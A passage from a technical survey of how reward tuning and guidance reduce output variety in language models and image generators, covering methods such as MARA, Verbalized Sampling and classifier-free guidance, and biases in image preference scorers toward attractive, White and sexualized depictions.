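A second test used open-ended chat prompts and a reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two common reinforcement learning methods that judge each answer against others to the same prompt:

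| Model | Score from a second reward model | Variety of *n*-grams | Variety of embeddings | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA with the reversed penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA's answers varied more in wording and scored higher with a reward model not used in training. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the larger of MARA's two gains over GRPO and RLOO is clearly distinguishable from noise. Variety of meaning, as measured by embeddings, fell under every method, including MARA.

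One likely reason is that MARA evens out the probabilities of individual texts, not of ideas. If one idea has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, making every wording equally likely gives the first idea 99% of the total probability.

The third test was in drug discovery, where a language model writes molecules as text and a simulation scores them. Adding MARA to REINVENT, an established method, increased the average number of different high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12%. Their broad structures were about as varied as before.

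MARA also relies on the verifier's scores to determine which answers pass the threshold. If a learned verifier scores good but unfamiliar answers below that threshold, MARA will not restore them.

### Typicality bias

Raters' typicality bias may be one source of reward gaps. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, to judge statements as truer when they are easy to read, and to accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe.

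Zhang and colleagues express the bias as part of the reward:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. A base model's log-probability for the answer is a proxy for familiarity, because base models learn which text is common. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt.

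To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters graded each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness grades, they found that the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness grade. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an α of 0.57 means that raters prefer an answer about 64% of the time if its tokens are typically 2.7 times as probable as the other answer's.

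Some of the measured bias toward familiar text could be a reasonable preference for better writing. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness and organization, and a base model may assign higher probability to clear, well-organized text.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

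If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and tuning simply raises their original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Applied to the four jokes, it gives these results:

| β | Exponent | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Effective number of jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
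| 1 | 1.57 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 58 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

The last column shows the Vendi score of a large sample, assuming the four jokes have nothing in common. All four jokes are equally good, but joke A was the most common before tuning, and with β = 0.1 it becomes nearly the only one.

These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For jokes of 15 tokens, the equivalent α would be 0.57/15, or 0.038, the exponent would be 1.38, and the four jokes would end up with probabilities of 0.45, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.07. The result also depends on the scale of the reward, since dividing all rewards by ten without changing β also divides the effective α by ten.

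Best-of-*n* sampling needs no such estimate, because it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a verifier scores joke A just above B, B just above C, and C just above D. If a chatbot draws four jokes and shows the one with the highest score, the user sees joke A whenever it is drawn at least once, which happens 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of the time. Joke B appears 12% of the time and joke C 1%. This distribution is almost the same as the one in the table with β = 0.1, and it would not change if the gaps in score were a thousand times smaller.

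Typicality bias explains why outputs would become conventional and not just alike. If the verifier instead scored joke D 0.1 higher than the other three for mentioning a goblin, and scored those three equally, the optimal policy with β = 0.01 would produce joke D 99.96% of the time, even though it is the least typical of the four.

### Asking for several answers at once

If tuning has concentrated a model on its most likely answer to each prompt, a different kind of prompt may still produce other answers. Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, adds an instruction such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" to the request. They argue that the most likely response to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, and that the most likely response to a request for a list is a set of related jokes. Requesting probabilities as well should produce a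 set that resembles the range of jokes the model saw in pretraining.

They compared these prompts on several leading models from 2025, with the same total number of answers for each method. The scores below measure how different the answers are in meaning, with 100 as the maximum:

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
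| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People who compared pairs of outputs also found more variety. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list, and 3.01 when it used Verbalized Sampling. The quality of poems stayed similar on average, though it fell somewhat for smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

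Zhang and colleagues also tested models on 40 questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state". In 100 responses, models covered 10% of the correct answers when asked for one at a time, 64% when asked for lists, and 67% with Verbalized Sampling. The share of responses that were correct fell from 100% to 96% with both lists and Verbalized Sampling. When Claude 4 Sonnet assigned probabilities to the 50 states, they were close to the states' relative frequencies in a large collection of pretraining text.

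Verbalized Sampling also produced better training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each prompt and trained smaller models on them. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% with problems written one at a time, 34.3% with problems from lists and 36.1% with problems from Verbalized Sampling.

In the table above, asking for a plain list achieves 59% to 89% of the gain in variety from Verbalized Sampling. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no clear advantage in also asking for probabilities. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o for as many answers as possible, with or without probabilities, and measured the total quality of the distinct answers as a share of the best possible total. With 50 answers to each open-ended question, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with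 a plain list and 8.7% with probabilities, while Llama scored 10.0% and 9.2%. Llama did slightly better with probabilities on simple questions with a fixed set of answers.

This comparison covers only two models, and Liu and colleagues asked for as many answers as possible instead of five. Still, it suggests that the main benefit comes from writing several answers in one reply, where the model has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them. But Liu and colleagues also found that asking for all answers at once made each answer up to two thirds shorter, and that quality declined further down the list.

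The success of these prompts shows that tuned models can still produce much of the variety that ordinary prompts don't bring out. It is weaker evidence for typicality bias, because asking for a list would help no matter why the model favored one answer.

### Why exact checkers can also narrow outputs

An exact checker rewards all correct answers equally, so it has no prototype, and the KL optimum keeps those answers in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers scaled up in proportion. If tuning reached this model, only the variety among wrong answers would be lost.

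In practice, models tuned with exact checkers often lose correct answers too. Dymetman cites several studies in which tuning made a single answer more likely to be correct, but sometimes made a large batch of answers less likely to contain a correct one than before. Two papers from 2026 explain how this could happen without any bias in the checker.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path that training takes. Each update favors an answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, because common answers appear more often in the training samples. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer *i* and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

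$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer the remaining 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The right-hand side of the equation is 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, so the more common correct answer becomes even more common relative to the other, although both earn the same reward. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the correct answers are at about 88% and 11%. The KL optimum with the same error rate would、have them at 66% and 33%, preserving their original 2:1 ratio.

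Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, but the equation assumes that there is no KL penalty and that the model has a separate adjustable number for each answer. A real language model shares its parameters among all answers. The drift also slows as errors disappear, because every remaining answer then earns about the average reward. A KL penalty counteracts the drift by pulling the answers back towards their original proportions, but this pull is weak when β is small and absent when developers drop the penalty.

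GX-Chen and colleagues' test with the numbers 1 and 2 fits this account. Those runs had a KL penalty and equal rewards, so at the optimum the two numbers would have kept their original proportions. Any run that settled on 2 had reversed the model's initial preference, so it could not have been at the optimum.

An answer can also be common because there are many ways to reach it. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time, even with an added reward for randomness. By analogy, a mathematical method that a model can write out in many ways might crowd out an equally valid method with fewer variants.

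Their remedy divides each reward by how often the answer occurs in the current batch. They tested it on puzzles with a known set of valid solutions, comparing the share of these that each tuned model found:

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules for genetic data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

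These are large gains on tasks where a program can tell whether two solutions are the same. The method would do little for jokes or essays, where almost every text in a batch appears only once and so has the same frequency. It also aims to make each answer's probability proportional to its reward, so an answer with half the reward of another would appear half as often. That works with a checker that gives wrong answers a reward of 0, but with a learned verifier the model could keep producing many mediocre answers.

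In Dymetman's explanation, a language model can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, because it only has to make each next word nearly certain. Reproducing all correct answers in their original proportions is much harder, because the model must adjust its choices at every point where those answers diverge. When β is small, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety, so training favors repeating one answer.

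He demonstrated this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The tuned model had access only to the previous symbol, so it could not check the last symbol against the first. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by repeating one symbol. With β = 0.1, it produced 000 alone 97% of the time. The filtered model would have given the other six correct sequences about half of its probability.

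In this example, the collapse made the model much more accurate. The model of the same limited type that best covered the filtered model's answers was more varied, but it was correct only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% before tuning. Dymetman also tried a model that used both earlier symbols and could represent the filtered model exactly. It still collapsed when β was small, though much less if training began with a larger β and then continued with the small one. He presents the argument as a qualitative prediction for language models, not a guarantee.

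In both explanations, tuning converges on correct answers that the model already favored, could reach in many ways, or could represent easily. These answers will often be conventional. A model may therefore learn during tuning to always give the textbook proof, even if the checker rewards all valid proofs equally.

### Simple verifiers and simple outputs

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes a separate link between learned verifiers and simplicity. It compares two ways to tune a generator to raters' preferences. Developers can train the generator directly on raters' comparisons, as DPO does, or first train a reward model on them and then tune the generator against it. The second method can't add any information about what raters want, and may lose some. The paper proves that both methods lead to the same result under ideal conditions, with reward models and generators that can represent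 equivalent sets of preferences.

In experiments on summarizing posts, the second route, training through a reward model, did better than direct training. Both routes started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same comparisons and loss function. In the second route, the generator wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones formed a new training pair. GPT-4o then compared the tuned models' summaries with summaries written by people. A 1.4-billion-parameter model won 49.7% of these comparisons after direct training and 56.1% after training through the reward model. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 54.9% and 60.8%.

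The proposed explanation is that judging is often easier than producing. Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one, and learning what makes a summary good may be easier than learning to write a good one. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to learn a simple verifier. Tuning against that verifier limits the search to generators that are optimal for some simple verifier, which takes less data than searching through all possible generators.

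A simple verifier can give some of its highest scores to complicated outputs. For example, proofs that satisfy a short set of checking rules can be very long and intricate. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the reference model's distribution multiplied by a function of the reward, so it keeps much of the reference model's complexity even if the reward is very simple.

A simple verifier can preserve variety in the features it ignores. If it ignores whether a story is set in Lagos or Lima, it gives both versions the same reward, and the optimum keeps them in their original proportions. But a verifier that has learned to reward little beyond lists and a confident tone will push every answer towards confident lists.

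The risk of simple outputs is greatest when the highest-scoring outputs are simple and the penalty is weak. If a verifier judged enthusiasm by counting exclamation marks, a generator with no penalty could earn the highest score by writing only exclamation marks. Better win rates for summaries don't show whether the summaries became less varied or complex. Those win rates also came from an AI judge, which may reward some of the same features as the reward model.

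## Image generators steered by classifiers and preference scores

Developers can strengthen a verifier's influence on an image generator by changing one number when they create a picture, without retraining. This makes the trade-off between higher scores and variety easier to follow than in language models.

### Classifier guidance

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to images and the model learns to remove it. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, moving the image in the direction that makes it more probable.

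In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance, which, as *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) explains, combines this direction with the gradient of a classifier's log-probability. If the aim is a picture of a lion, each step makes the image both cleaner and easier to classify as a lion. *Don't Play Favorites* (2023) gives the distribution from which the method tries to sample:

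$$p_s(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\;p(\text{class}\mid x)^{\,s}.$$

At strength *s* = 1, this is the ordinary distribution of images in the class, by Bayes' rule. Developers raise *s* because the images then often match their class better, though they vary less. The formula has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with $p(x)$ as the reference model, $\log p(\text{class}\mid x)$ as the reward and *s* in place of 1/β.

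The two bird species, with mean beak lengths of −1 and +1 and a variance of 1, show what happens as *s* rises. For the long-beaked species, the logarithm of the guided density is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{x^2}{2}+s\,x-(s-1)\ln\cosh x.$$

The density peaks where the slope is zero, at $x = s-(s-1)\tanh x$. The curvature there gives a local variance of $1/\big(1+(s-1)(1-\tanh^2 x)\big)$, which measures how tightly the outputs cluster around the peak.

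| Strength *s* | Peak | Local variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.45 | 0.26 |

At *s* = 5 the peak has moved from 1 to about 1.43 and the local variance has nearly halved, so the birds are both exaggerated and more alike.

The same result comes from taking real long-beaked birds and keeping each with probability $p(\text{long}\mid x)^{s-1}$. At $s = 5$, this keeps 6% of the birds with a beak length of 0, 60% of those at 1 and 93% of those at 2. Most of the discarded birds could be mistaken for the other species. This ideal form of guidance only changes how often each real kind of bird appears, whereas a search for the highest score would lengthen the beak without limit.

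*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that guided sampling only weakly approximates such a product of distributions. Guidance acts on noisy images, and sharpening a noisy distribution has a different effect from sharpening the clean one and then adding noise.

### Guidance without a classifier

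Ho and Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance in 2022. By Bayes' rule, a classifier's gradient equals the difference between two directions that a generator can calculate itself, one for images that fit the prompt and one for images in general. At each step, the generator therefore calculates a direction with the prompt, $v(x\mid c)$, and one without it, $v(x)$, and combines them:

$$v_\gamma(x\mid c)=\gamma\,v(x\mid c)+(1-\gamma)\,v(x).$$

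The strength γ corresponds to *s*. Suppose a step would brighten a pixel by 3 units with the prompt "lion" and by 2 units without it. At γ = 5, the guided step brightens it by 5 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 7 units. The prompt makes a difference of 1 unit, which guidance multiplies by five.

Ho and Salimans demonstrated the effect with three classes of points in a plane. As they increased the guidance strength, the points of each class moved away from the other classes and gathered in smaller regions. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) traces how variety is lost during sampling when a class has several clusters. Early on, guidance pulls the unfinished samples toward the average of the clusters, which makes far fewer of them enter some regions later. Near the end, it pulls the samples within each cluster closer together, which removes fine differences even as the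 images look sharper.

Pfrommer and colleagues worked out the guided distribution exactly for a simplified case. They assume the generator has learned several distinct clusters for a prompt but only a single bell curve for images in general, because images generated without a prompt tend to be much worse. This curve sits at the center of the clusters and is as wide as one of them. Guidance then multiplies each cluster's distance from the overall center by γ and concentrates the outputs around a single image, the one the guided generator produces when all the starting noise values are zero. This image is the diffusion counterpart of the StyleGAN face that Grace's defender made from a list of zeros.

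In their one-dimensional example, a prompt has two equal clusters centered on −3 and 3, each with variance 1. At γ = 3, their formula moves the centers to −9 and 9 and then tilts both clusters inward, so the median output in the upper cluster is about 8.1, while almost no real member of that cluster lies above 6. Guidance can therefore produce true caricatures when the model of images in general is crude.

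The concentration has a limit, so the outputs don't shrink to a single point however high γ is. Pfrommer and colleagues report both effects in large pretrained image generators, although the concentration on one image was limited.

Classifier-free guidance uses no learned verifier or human preferences. The exaggeration and sameness it causes come from the sampling method, so they would appear even in a generator that was never tuned to please people. Generators can also produce uniform images for other reasons. In *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025) prompted a fast image generator with plain ImageNet class names and got images that lacked diversity. They got more varied images by starting from real photographs with added noise instead of from pure noise.

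### Scores for images and how to optimize them

Many scores for images build on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into embeddings. Training brings the embedding of an image close to that of its own caption and moves it away from other captions. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings,

$$\mathrm{CLIP}(x,c)=\frac{\langle \mathcal V(x),\mathcal T(c)\rangle}{\lVert\mathcal V(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mathcal T(c)\rVert},$$

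where $\mathcal V$ processes the image *x* and $\mathcal T$ the caption *c*. It measures whether a picture matches its description, and its training used no ratings of quality.

PickScore has the same form, but its developers retrained CLIP on more than 500,000 human choices between generated images. People were asked to click the image they personally preferred. ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS) series are also reward models, trained on rankings of several images for the same prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor scores an image's appearance and ignores the prompt.

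Developers can select the best of several images, adjust the generator's weights to raise a score, or leave the weights alone and adjust the noise from which an image starts. ReNO, a widely used method of noise optimization, searches for

$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i R_i\big(G(\varepsilon,c),c\big)-L_{\mathrm{reg}}(\varepsilon)\Big).$$

Here *G* is the generator, the $R_i$ are scores with weights $\lambda_i$, and the last term penalizes unusual noise. The search typically takes about 50 gradient steps. Because the generator still turns the noise into a picture, the results usually look much more natural than images made by changing pixels to raise a classifier's score.

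### What changes as the score rises

A moderate amount of optimization can produce clear improvements. In *ComfyGI*, Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2024) repeatedly changed the prompt, the sampling settings or the generator itself and kept the change that raised the ImageReward score most. On 42 prompts, the median score rose by about 50%. Colors became brighter, shapes became clearer, and a misspelled shop sign ended up correct. A hundred people compared the original and optimized images, and the optimized ones had a median win rate of about 90%.

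Part of this gain came from switching to better generators, and comparing pairs of images can't show whether the optimized images had become more alike. Optimizing further can cause worse problems. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists several from earlier work: high-scoring images that don't match the prompt, tuned generators that lose the ability to count objects, and generators that turn different starting noise into the same high-scoring image.

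Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether tuned generators can still make images that most people would find unattractive. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add requests for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colors or a gloomy mood. They measured how conventionally attractive the images were using HPSv3 with the original captions. A lower score suggests the generator followed the unusual request.

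| Generator | HPSv3 score of images with requested flaws |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.5 |
| The same, tuned for following prompts | 6.6 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 10.7 |
| Flux Dev | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux, tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 12.8 |

The three versions of Stable Diffusion are the most informative. Tuning the generator for prompt-following, with a benchmark that counts objects and checks their colors and positions, left the score almost unchanged. Tuning the same generator on PickScore raised the score by four points. This suggests that the reward used in tuning, rather than tuning itself, caused the drift toward conventional beauty.

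A generator can score higher and still follow the request. An AI judge found that the PickScore version matched the unusual prompts about as often as the untuned one, perhaps with prettier versions of the requested flaws. DanceFlux did much worse. In about 64% of cases, its image showed the requested unattractive qualities no better than the image it made without being asked for them.

Flux Krea did best among the Flux image generators. Its developers tuned it to their own taste instead of a general standard, but they also started from a less heavily tuned model, so the choice of taste may not explain the whole difference.

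### How reward models score unconventional images

Guo and colleagues tested the scorers separately from the generators. They gave each scorer an unconventional prompt and two images, one made from that prompt and one from the ordinary caption. They had already used a large AI model, whose ratings agreed closely with people's, to determine which image fitted the prompt better.

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Chose the better-fitting image |
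|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

Several of the preference models started from CLIP or BLIP, which both match images with text. The original networks could recognize what the prompts described, so the failures are unlikely to come from difficulty understanding the prompts. Preference training probably made the scorers give general appeal more weight than fidelity to the prompt.

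The way HPSv3's developers collected its training data may have made this worse. Raters had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to take part, and the developers kept only image pairs for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. Guo and colleagues point out that this filtering discards disagreement, where unconventional tastes would show up.

The scorers also gave unhappy faces lower scores. Guo and colleagues made pictures of happy people and edited the pictures so the people looked angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 gave the matching image the higher score in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP was right in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases.

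Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 real photographs from a photography site, all of which used effects such as blur or film grain on purpose, and generated a clean image of each scene. Even when the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, and Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. The paintings' average would rank tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators, though the comparison is rough because the generators worked from different prompts.

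Guo and colleagues dispute the objection that poor lighting and blur are simply defects. They argue that only lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and that even blur can be deliberate. They accept that a tool should by default give most people what they like, but object when that default overrides an explicit request. This seems right for a scorer meant to measure how well an image fits its prompt, but less so for one meant to measure only general appeal.

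### Attractive faces

Preference scores have a particularly strong effect on faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces described as AI-generated, although half were photographs. Among the photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

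Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces along 40 attributes, such as age, hair and face shape, to see whether scorers had learned the same tendency. Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for four of the five preference models they tested, with correlations ranging from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. The correlation was weaker, at 0.30, for ImageReward, whose raters' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. The controls, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor, did not show the same pattern.

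The editing tool may have changed other things along with attractiveness, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in two sets of real photographs, where editing errors can't be the reason. ImageReward gave 0.79 to an attractive face from a 2022 generator that had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, and 0.51 to a cleaner but deliberately unattractive face from a 2026 generator.

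Optimization can produce the preferred result almost regardless of the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1. The faces' average attractiveness, as scored by a network trained on human ratings, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A longer run gave very attractive faces whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face. Tuning the weights of two other generators on HPSv2.1 and PickScore also made faces more attractive, younger and more often female.

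The scorer clearly contributed here, because the same generator had followed the prompt before optimization. But in the longer optimization run, a classifier labeled all 300 faces White both before and after, so the uniformity came from the generator.

Part of the bias is easy to remove from a score. Mannering and colleagues subtracted a multiple of each face's estimated attractiveness from its HPSv3 score, which cut the score's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 for images from one generator. Someone has to identify the bias before making this correction, and it doesn't correct for other features that raters happen to like.

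Commercial generators also produce unusually attractive faces when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 generators in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, using prompts that named an occupation or a group but never mentioned looks. Twenty-three generators had enough rated images to analyze, and human raters judged the faces from each of them more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. By automated measures, 23% of all generated faces and 37% of those from prompts for women scored above the median professional fashion model.

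Faces like these are not typical of the population, so they fit the idea of a caricature better than that of a prototype, although they may be typical of the pictures that raters preferred. Alvero and colleagues note that successive generators differ in training data, preference tuning, filtering and design, so their audit can't show which of these is responsible. Aesthetic scores may also have shaped the results before training, since developers use them to filter training images. Prompts can also elicit exaggeration directly. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) reports that positive descriptions of appearance produced unrealistic physical ideals, while negative ones consistently produced sexualized images.

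### Changes in race, gender and clothing

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to test whether raising a quality score changes the people in a picture. They ran 100 steps per image on the generators SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a fast version of PixArt-α.

One set of prompts described full-body photos of men and women in everyday situations, such as holding a book or riding a bike. Optimizing with PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The exposed share of the body also grew 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The largest increase in flagged images, 25 points, came from optimizing PixArt-α with PickScore. On SD-Turbo, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor also raised the share of flagged images more for women than for men.

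A second experiment used prompts such as "photo of a doctor" that didn't specify race or gender. The researchers first found starting noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender, then optimized that noise for a score. Averaged over the three generators, optimizing for HPS made 89.2% of non-White people appear White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who already appeared White almost always stayed that way. Optimizing for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of women into men, and optimizing for CLIP did so for more than 26%.

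The scorers must have had a large effect on these shifts, though the generators may also have contributed. The starting noise came from a special search, so any further change to it might return the picture to the kind of doctor the generator usually produces. But the results differed greatly between scores on the same generators. When Abdel Magid and colleagues minimized the scores instead, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward more people came to look Black. A return to the generator's default would not depend on whether the scores were maximized or minimized.

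The exact percentages are less certain. The researchers classified race and gender by comparing the images' CLIP embeddings with those of photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, and HPS also builds on CLIP. They also included a supposedly neutral score based on fine detail, but it rewards detail according to the main text and penalizes it according to the formula in the appendix.

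Scores for existing images show a similar pattern, even when they aren't used to steer a generator. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared sets of images that differed mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average, even for descriptions such as "dishonest". For occupations, scorers tended to favor the gender that holds most of the jobs. Men scored higher in some majority-female occupations, but women did not score higher in any majority-male occupation.

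This is some of the best evidence that scorers reward the typical member of a category, since a picture of a nurse scores higher when the person resembles most nurses. But the preference for White people when the descriptions are unrelated looks more like a general bias than a judgment of what is typical for the prompt. The direction of the gender shift also depends on both the prompt and the scorer. When Mannering and colleagues optimized plain portraits with HPSv2.1, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 changed the other way. Optimizing the occupation pictures with ImageReward or CLIP instead turned many women into men.

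### Are generated faces more average than real ones?

If generators favored typical faces, the faces they produce should lie closer to the average than real faces do. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested this with 400 photographs of real faces, 400 faces from StyleGAN2 and 400 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Software located 478 points on each face. They grouped the faces by gender and by four racial categories, averaged the points of the real faces in each group to get a prototype, and measured every face's distance from its group's prototype.

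The average distance from the prototypes was 0.053 for real faces, 0.046 for StyleGAN2 and 0.047 for Firefly. Both generators' gaps from real faces were statistically significant and about half the standard deviation among faces. The prototypes were averages of the real faces, which slightly reduced the real faces' distances. But people had screened out images with obvious errors, which may have removed some of the oddest generated faces.

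In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues found the same tendency by another method. Face-recognition neural networks placed AI faces closer to the center of the range of faces than real ones. People who were exceptionally good at recognizing faces were more likely to judge the most central faces as artificial.

StyleGAN2's training used a discriminator but no preference score, so human preferences can't explain why its faces are more average. A more likely cause is that such generators produce their best images from regions where they have seen many examples, and users often restrict sampling to those regions to avoid errors. For Firefly, a commercial product, the effects of sampling and tuning are harder to separate.

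An average shape doesn't necessarily make a generated face more convincing. Ivory and Nightingale compared their measurements with earlier judgments of whether each face was real or synthetic, and found that people were about equally accurate however close a face was to the average. They suggest that measured averageness may not closely match the averageness people perceive. Skin, lighting and expression, which measurements of facial points don't capture, may also affect how typical a face looks.

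## How alike tuned language models' outputs are, and which training stage makes them so

Researchers can optimize an image generator for a new score and see how its pictures change. Outsiders can rarely do this with the leading chatbots, so most studies of language models measure how alike the finished models' answers are without identifying the cause. A few developers release a copy of their model after each training stage, and comparing the copies shows which stages make its answers less varied.

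### Repetition within and across chatbots

The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The team wanted real requests with many good answers, so they took 37,426 short requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to separate those with one right answer from those with several. The roughly 26,000 open-ended requests became a dataset called Infinity-Chat. More than half ask for creative writing, and about 15% ask for ideas.

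Jiang and colleagues chose 100 of these requests and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They used a temperature of 1 and excluded only the least likely words at each step, which allows a lot of randomness. They calculated the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, which is 1 for identical answers. For the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

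Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

More randomness made outputs only slightly less alike. When Jiang and colleagues doubled the temperature and used min-p sampling, which discards words much less probable than the most likely one, about 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

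*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the probabilities models give to each possible next word. A model typically puts most of the probability on a few acceptable words and spreads the rest over a long tail of both acceptable and senseless ones. Raising the temperature moves probability into the tail, so the model produces more nonsense along with more variety.

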